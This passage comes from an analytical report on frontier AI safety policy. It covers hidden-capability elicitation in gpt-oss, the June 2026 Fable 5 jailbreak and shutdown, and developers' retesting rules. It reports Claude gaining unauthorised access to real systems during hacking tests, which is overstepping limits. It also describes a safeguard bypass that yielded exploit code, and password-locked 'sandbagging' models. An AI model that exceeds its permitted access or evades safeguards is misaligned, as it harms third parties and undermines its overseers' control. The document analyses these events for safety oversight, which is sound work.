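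Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It needs only a way to grade answers, but the model has to produce some good answers before training can reward them. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that rarely found the right answer.

These results make OpenAI's cybersecurity finding more convincing. The company relied mostly on reinforcement learning, but it also trained gpt-oss on successful CTF attempts by a stronger model, a forerunner of o3, and saw no improvement. If gpt-oss had much hidden skill at these challenges, training on those examples would probably have revealed it. The evidence is weaker for simulated attacks on networks, because OpenAI did not train the model on successful examples of them.

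Abilities that researchers hide on purpose may also be easier to recover than those hidden for other reasons. In a small experiment, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied abilities that some prompt could already reveal. Their method cannot show what a model might gain from new tools, better scaffolding or a large fine-tuning run that teaches it new abilities. A developer could therefore recover every hidden ability and still set the hazard tier too low for how the model is later used.

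### Whether outsiders could do better

OpenAI's result is an upper bound only if outsiders cannot do much better. Most of them probably can't, because the company used its most effective training methods and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice has.

Outside experts also pushed OpenAI to strengthen its fine-tuning. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR suggested training data that more closely resembled the test on published laboratory procedures, and OpenAI then added the exercises with planted errors. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth. However, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, while attackers have no such deadline.

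The scaffolding was also basic. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better designs could help, and cite earlier work on Incalmo, a toolkit that greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's attacks on simulated networks. A score of zero on OpenAI's networks with a command line and a browser is therefore weak evidence of what gpt-oss could do with a toolkit like Incalmo. The training data also contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI's model card describes the cybersecurity scores as likely lower bounds, since better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. The study comes closer to testing the worst case for fine-tuning than the worst case for everything an attacker could build around the model.

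The attacker OpenAI imagined might also not have to pay for the training. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download that version and would only have to remove its refusals. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider such cases.

OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content according to a written policy, and published new safety evaluations that used the original models as a baseline. An outside version that clearly beat OpenAI's scores would disprove the upper bound, but the lack of a published one would not confirm it, because an attacker has no reason to publish.

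### Better methods after the release

Even if nobody could have beaten OpenAI's attempt in August 2025, the weights will remain available as methods improve. Wallace and colleagues give some reasons to expect only modest gains. gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release, so more of the same training had less left to improve. OpenAI had also cut some of the biology data in the model's original training by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This suggests that an attacker could not improve gpt-oss much just by restoring that data. The researchers acknowledge that restoring the documents OpenAI had removed as hazardous might help, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

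The hacking failures leave more room for improvement. Scaffolding could stop a slow command or make the model return to an approach it had abandoned. Newer models could also write this scaffolding, or supply better examples than OpenAI's 2025 models could. But the AI Security Institute found that older models used large token budgets less effectively than newer ones, so some later methods may do little for gpt-oss.

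How much the model can improve without changing tier depends on its safety margin below the High level, which outsiders can't calculate. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. It described its final decision as a holistic judgement that also considers threats and safeguards.

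The evidence suggests that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was closer to the High level in biology than in cybersecurity. METR describes o3 as close to High. o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. In cybersecurity, it considered its best released models to be well below High. A moderate improvement in methods would therefore be more likely to make gpt-oss's biology tier wrong than its cybersecurity tier.

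### The choice of comparison

OpenAI gave extra weight to marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. This is reasonable, because if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding gpt-oss prevents little harm. OpenAI probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage over the other open-weight models, because it did not fine-tune those models for harm or give them the same tools.

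But the answer depends on what other developers release. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and gpt-oss looked less risky by comparison. OpenAI found that these models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and used this to support its conclusion that the release would not significantly advance the state of the art.

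If every developer reasons this way, the total danger can grow through small steps. Ten releases that each beat the last by two points would raise the best available score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could push open-weight models to High or beyond, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

For the comparison, OpenAI tested o3 without refusals in biology to estimate what someone could get from it by evading its safeguards. However, OpenAI could still block o3's users or withdraw the model, so equal scores do not mean that o3 and gpt-oss pose equal risks.

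Marginal risk is especially unsuitable for detecting tier drift. As stronger models become available, gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker can already do, so its marginal risk falls. In December 2025, four months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models were likely to be High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Meanwhile, better tools and fine-tuning may raise gpt-oss's effective capability towards the High level.

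## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

OpenAI can't take back gpt-oss, but Anthropic keeps its models' weights private and can switch them off. On June 12, 2026, it shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users, hours after receiving an order from the US government. It had launched the models three days earlier and had not retrained them since. The government acted because researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

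### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, explains that they have different names because their safeguards differ. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and limited access to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Fable 5 kept the safeguards and went on general sale.

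Fable 5's most visible protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for possible misuse. If they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not be close to getting anything dangerous.

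Anthropic did not claim these safeguards were unbreakable. Its main concern was a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. Outside researchers competing for rewards found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic expected people to find narrower bypasses, and planned to detect and block attacks that used them.

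### From warning to shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

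Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

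The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users' access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

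### The return in stages

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The second letter also exempted these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. However, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained offline until July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

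Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change, a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. This figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained of restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

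In his June 30 letter, Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as grounds for lifting the controls, DW reports. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

These commitments mostly concern future conduct and don't establish how secure Fable 5 had to be before it could return. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed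 that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, its tests only weakly support the original order.

### Why a failed safeguard can change a tier

In April, Anthropic had considered its first Mythos-class model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. It made Fable 5 generally available in June because it believed its safeguards had become strong enough to stop customers from using the most dangerous abilities. If those safeguards failed completely, any customer would in effect have Mythos 5.

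The decision to release Fable 5 therefore depended on two findings, one about what the model could do and one about how well the safeguards contained it. Amazon's report challenged only the finding about the safeguards. Nobody had fine-tuned the model or discovered that it was better at hacking than Anthropic had thought.

The weakness was presumably there at launch, so the original assessment of the safeguards had missed it. Its discovery then increased the risk. A rule that requires new tests only after a modification would not have caught either problem.

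A failed safeguard also requires different tests than a gain in capability does. AISI and others had already measured how well Mythos-class models could hack. Officials now needed to know how much of that ability the bypass made available, and for which tasks.

### How serious the finding was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the flaws as minor and previously known, and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic disclosed on June 30 that the model had written it.

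Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She argued that defenders need this kind of help to find and repair flaws. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* (2026) that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

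The government's case rests more on the danger of the capabilities the safeguards restricted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). CyberScoop reports that a second researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards within days of the release, and that officials reasoned that if Americans could do this, foreign adversaries could too.

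Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. That would greatly strengthen the government's case, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

The comparison with weaker models doesn't fully settle whether the bypass was narrow. Strong and weak models can both find easy flaws, so the results don't show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code with the same technique. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, but neither side's public account describes one. Still, Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing to contradict this. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's description of the bypass as narrow, though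 officials had little time to establish that on June 12.

### Whether the response was proportionate

Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of advanced models. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown, and the signatories of the open letter warned that defenders were losing some of their best tools.

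Amazon's finding is a particularly weak justification for withdrawing Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards for selected partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about what those partners could do. The government may have had other concerns about Mythos 5, such as access by foreign partners, but it restored this more powerful version first, to approved US organisations.

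Government officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Later events partly support this account. Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique within three weeks, but the fix also caused more refusals of legitimate work.

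A smaller step might have been enough. Anthropic already sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have done the same with all requests to find or repair software flaws while both sides studied the bypass. This would have inconvenienced programmers, but other users could have kept Fable 5. The main accounts of the negotiations don't mention such a proposal from either side.

### The part played by politics

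Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was challenging the label in court. During the June dispute, an unnamed official complained to Axios that the company had consulted an expert, Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". The complaint has no bearing on whether her technical review was correct. In September, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that personality differences had "added fuel to the fire".

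Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and some evidence supports him. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. An official also said Anthropic was singled out because no other model on the market exceeded the level of ability Mythos had reached. Anthropic was not the only company affected that month, since OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request.

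Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security caution. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that the security concern was real and that bad relations made it harder for the two sides to agree on a quick repair.

### How the trigger worked

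The process worked quickly as an alarm. Amazon reported the problem two days after the release, the government issued its order within about a day, and users lost access less than five hours later. By comparison, the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. Restoring access to Fable 5, however, took nearly three weeks.

The warning came from an outside company, rather than from Anthropic's monitoring or the tests that Anthropic and the government had run before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Outsiders can therefore provide a valuable check, but in this case it depended on whether a company with a direct line to senior officials chose to call them.

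The legal standard had little to do with safeguards. One of the rules Lutnick cited lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. This test concerns who might obtain the product, and doesn't specify how capable a model must be, or how much a bypass must reveal, before the department can require a licence.

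It was also doubtful whether the rule applied to AI models that people use over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access when Lutnick acted. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

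On June 18, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick asking for the missing criteria. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they asked what technical tests supported the order, whether the department had measured other models against the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to regain access, and who would decide.

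In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to. A June 2 executive order had invited developers to share powerful models with the government before release, and Kessler warned that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not do so.

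After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of a bypass from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others can find the technique. For example, a bypass that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021, would rate high if no other tool could yet find the flaw, but it rates 0 today because every security scanner can detect it.

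A bypass that adds nothing beyond existing tools scores zero overall, regardless of the other answers. Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero, based on Anthropic's account of its tests. A government official might reasonably want someone other than the developer to compare the bypass with existing tools.

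## Developers' own rules for retesting released models

The scale that Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 dispute rates a bypass after someone reports it. Developers' general safety policies also set out when they must reassess a model they have already tested. These policies are voluntary, and companies often rewrite them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The policy once had a clause to address models that stay the same while people get better at using them, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

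### Fourfold compute or six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set several Capability Thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft, which were stricter than the default ASL-2 protections required for models well below every threshold.

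Anthropic used preliminary tests to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model that met either of two conditions counted as notably more capable and needed its own comprehensive assessment.

The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute. A model's effective compute has risen by a factor of *K* if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have with *K* times as much training compute. This is similar to compute-equivalent gain, but Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training, on a weighted mix of data such as code and science. Anthropic called the measure an open research question and said it might switch to a different one.

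Each new model was compared with the last fully assessed model, not the last one released, so small improvements added up. If three successive models each improved on the one before by a factor of 1.5, the total improvement would be a factor of about 3.4, too small to require a full assessment. A fourth such model would bring the total to about 5 and require one.

The second condition was that "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic included better prompts and agent scaffolding among these methods. It measured their progress in calendar time because it had no more precise metric for their effect.

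A rough calculation from Anthropic's own figures suggests that, for a released model, the six-month condition would usually have prompted a retest long before the fourfold compute condition did. In a footnote to another threshold, the company estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year. It attributed a factor of 4.2 to larger training runs, 2.8 to more efficient algorithms and 3 to post-training enhancements, and called the last figure informal. Only the enhancements can still improve a finished model. At a factor of 3 a year, they would raise its effective compute about 1.7-fold (√3) in six months and would take about 15 months to raise it fourfold.

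But averages don't show sudden jumps. Most of the individual techniques in the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gain improved results on some test as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, so one new technique could exceed the fourfold limit in a week. The policy let Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, order a full assessment at any time, but didn't require one after such a discovery.

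The wording also left it unclear when the six months began for a model already on sale. Anthropic promised preliminary assessments of "both new and existing models, as needed", and compared each one with the last model of any kind to be fully assessed. On one reading, each full assessment of a new model restarted the six months for all the old ones. A company that releases a stronger model every few months might then never have to retest its older models. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decided what it meant.

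### What a full assessment had to show

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It defined widely accessible techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The company therefore had to plan for ordinary progress in prompting, tools and fine-tuning, but not for a breakthrough or for what a rich government might build.

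Testers had to assume that attackers might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, so they tested versions not trained to refuse. They also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

Anthropic also left a safety margin below the threshold to allow for changes in the months after the test. A customer might modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, or a thief might steal the weights and improve them. Anthropic gave no figure for the margin and said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

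The assessment had to forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would score on the same tasks in the next round of testing. A developer can later compare such forecasts with the results to learn whether its safety margins were large enough. Anthropic described its forecasts as informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them when judging risk.

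Anthropic set in advance what it would do if a retest moved a released model to a higher tier. If the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If the stricter protections weren't ready, it could use interim measures such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one.

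Anthropic had to review and reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards on a separate timetable, at least once a year. It also had to specify beforehand what evidence would show that the system was still operating within the accepted range of risk.

### The trouble with frequent tests

Anthropic's 2023 policy set the retesting interval at three months. Anthropic doubled it to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. When Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, it also disclosed that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously and that the company had finished its latest round of testing three days late, which gave staff time to improve their elicitation.

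The 2023 policy also set numbers that later versions left out. It told testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and it required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and the dangerous level. With that buffer, retesting after a fourfold increase was meant to reveal the danger in time. But Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

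Anthropic's reasons for lengthening the interval from three months to six are fairly convincing. Project Zero's Naptime experiment showed that a test without suitable tools can badly underrate a model, so a poor test every three months could miss far more than a good one every six. But the longer interval also gave outsiders twice as much time to improve on the company's last result. Anthropic could have kept a short automated check every three months and done the thorough assessment every six.

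### From thresholds to risk reports

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to prove that its models were below the thresholds. On February 10, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

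Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also stopped listing the exact protections that future levels of ability would require, because it had found such lists too rigid.

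Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model the company offers to the public on a given date no more than 30 days before publication. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating research. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

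Both events concern a more capable model, so a new scaffold, a cheaper way to fine-tune or a newly discovered bypass doesn't require an extra analysis, however much it changes what people can do with an old model. If such a change came the day after one report's cut-off date, the next report might not appear for about seven months, because the first could take up to a month to come out and the second could follow six months later.

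The new system is better for released models in some ways. Anthropic must now include each old model in every report for as long as it offers the model, whether or not anyone has found it notably more capable. Because the reports cover safeguards and risk together, Anthropic also has to discuss its protections at least twice a year instead of once. It must disclose noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the protections it described last time. It must also state the absolute risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. This avoids a weakness in OpenAI's marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, which makes an old model look safer as others overtake it.

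However, the policy no longer includes the six-month elicitation clause, the minimum fine-tuning for tests, the headroom for modified models or the two forecasts. Anthropic must give evidence about each model's capabilities, but it can analyse similar models together and doesn't have to run new tests on an old model. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, suggests how this works in practice. The misalignment section is more than 60 pages long, and about one of those pages covers models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. That may be reasonable, since an argument that the strongest models pose little risk will often cover weaker ones too, but the argument is less reliable if an older model has weaker safeguards.

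The consequences of a bad result are also less definite. Under version 2.2, Anthropic applied stricter protections if it failed to show that a model was below a threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must also approve the report.

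GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't follow. That argument looks weaker for released models. Competition may explain why Anthropic would not promise to pause development alone, but it doesn't explain why the company stopped promising to forecast how far elicitation will improve.

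### What changed in the August 2026 report

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with extensive access to important systems will sabotage them in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) report that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

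The incidents happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

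Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives a more cautious version of the company's reasoning. Anthropic made a series of claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It concluded that these supported a rating of "very low", but chose "only low due to increased uncertainty". The two accounts are compatible if the incidents made Anthropic less certain. Mowshowitz also points out that one of the claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which by itself would prevent a lower overall rating.

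The new rating therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic measured an increase in any released model's ability. It also covers a different group of models from the old one. The strongest model covered in February was Claude Opus 4.6, while the August assessment centred on Mythos 5 and Model 2. A rating for everything a company runs can rise because the company has added a more dangerous model, learned something about an old one, or come to trust its evidence less. A customer who still uses Opus 4.6 can't tell from the rating alone whether the risk from that model has changed.

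The fourth incident does provide evidence about an old model. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic published its February rating of "very low", but the company didn't know about it until August. Some of the evidence against that rating therefore already existed when Anthropic chose it, so the rating may have been too optimistic from the start.

The August report revised a second judgement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its bioweapon classifiers, and that it downgraded its February verdict. A safeguard was missing, but again nobody had improved a model, so a rule triggered only by greater capability would not have required Anthropic to look for the gap. The periodic reporting requirement meant the company had to tell the public, though months after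 the gap began.

The report would have been less useful in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, which was about hacking. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as an ability to watch but set no threshold for them, and version 3.4 doesn't set one either. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report leaves cyber risks out of its main threats. He accepts that Anthropic may not consider them catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

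### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic sets the thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them. Its policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers models the company considers "highly capable" and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

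METR has reviewed parts of the reports anyway. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

Two of METR's reviews covered sections of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed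 the company's early warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in the August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the point at which the company would start to worry, but that it was less confident of this than before.

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, a week before the date the report covers. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives little reason to expect it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, developers will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would allow such changes only with much stronger justification than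 companies now give, particularly when a model is about to cross the threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also started with a compute rule and later dropped it. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 version has no such number and no fixed interval. It applies to a new or updated deployment if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address.

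OpenAI's 2025 framework gives several examples of what calls for testing. One is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if it means the old reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Such changes include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding a major feature. Another example is a minor update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable. A third is an agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's staff use it.

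This OpenAI rule is the closest of the developers' rules to change impact analysis, because it requires OpenAI to consider whether its old evidence still fits the new conditions. The rule would cover a chatbot that gains a web browser and the ability to run code, provided OpenAI judged the change significant. Boeing's experience with MCAS shows that such a judgement can have serious consequences.

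The rule doesn't cover improvements that outsiders make. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI acknowledges this problem and treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model. It promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. The principle is sound, but the promise has no date or measurable condition, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept it.

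Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, began with the most specific rule of the three. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions dropped both numbers, and the laboratory instead sets alert thresholds, which are scores meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level.

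Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's risks when it first releases the model outside the company. It also assesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It stops these assessments when it retires the model or releases a more capable one. Stopping when a more capable model is released saves work, but it could end the reviews while many people still use the older model.

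METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen companies and lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among their shared features. But policies that schedule evaluations can still differ on whether the schedule covers released models. The table compares the three companies' rules on this point.

| Policy | What requires a new assessment | Fixed interval | If only outsiders' methods improve |
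|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or accumulated elicitation advances | Six months | Covered by the six-month clause, though its starting point is unclear |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A significantly more capable model | Risk Report every three to six months | Can wait for the next report |
| OpenAI, first version (December 2023) | More than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | No specific trigger |
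| OpenAI, 2025 version | A new or changed deployment that existing reports don't adequately cover | None | General promise to follow new techniques |
| Google DeepMind, first version (May 2024) | Sixfold rise in effective compute, or progress in fine-tuning | Three months | Covered for fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | A first release, or a later version with new capabilities or materially better performance | None | No specific trigger |

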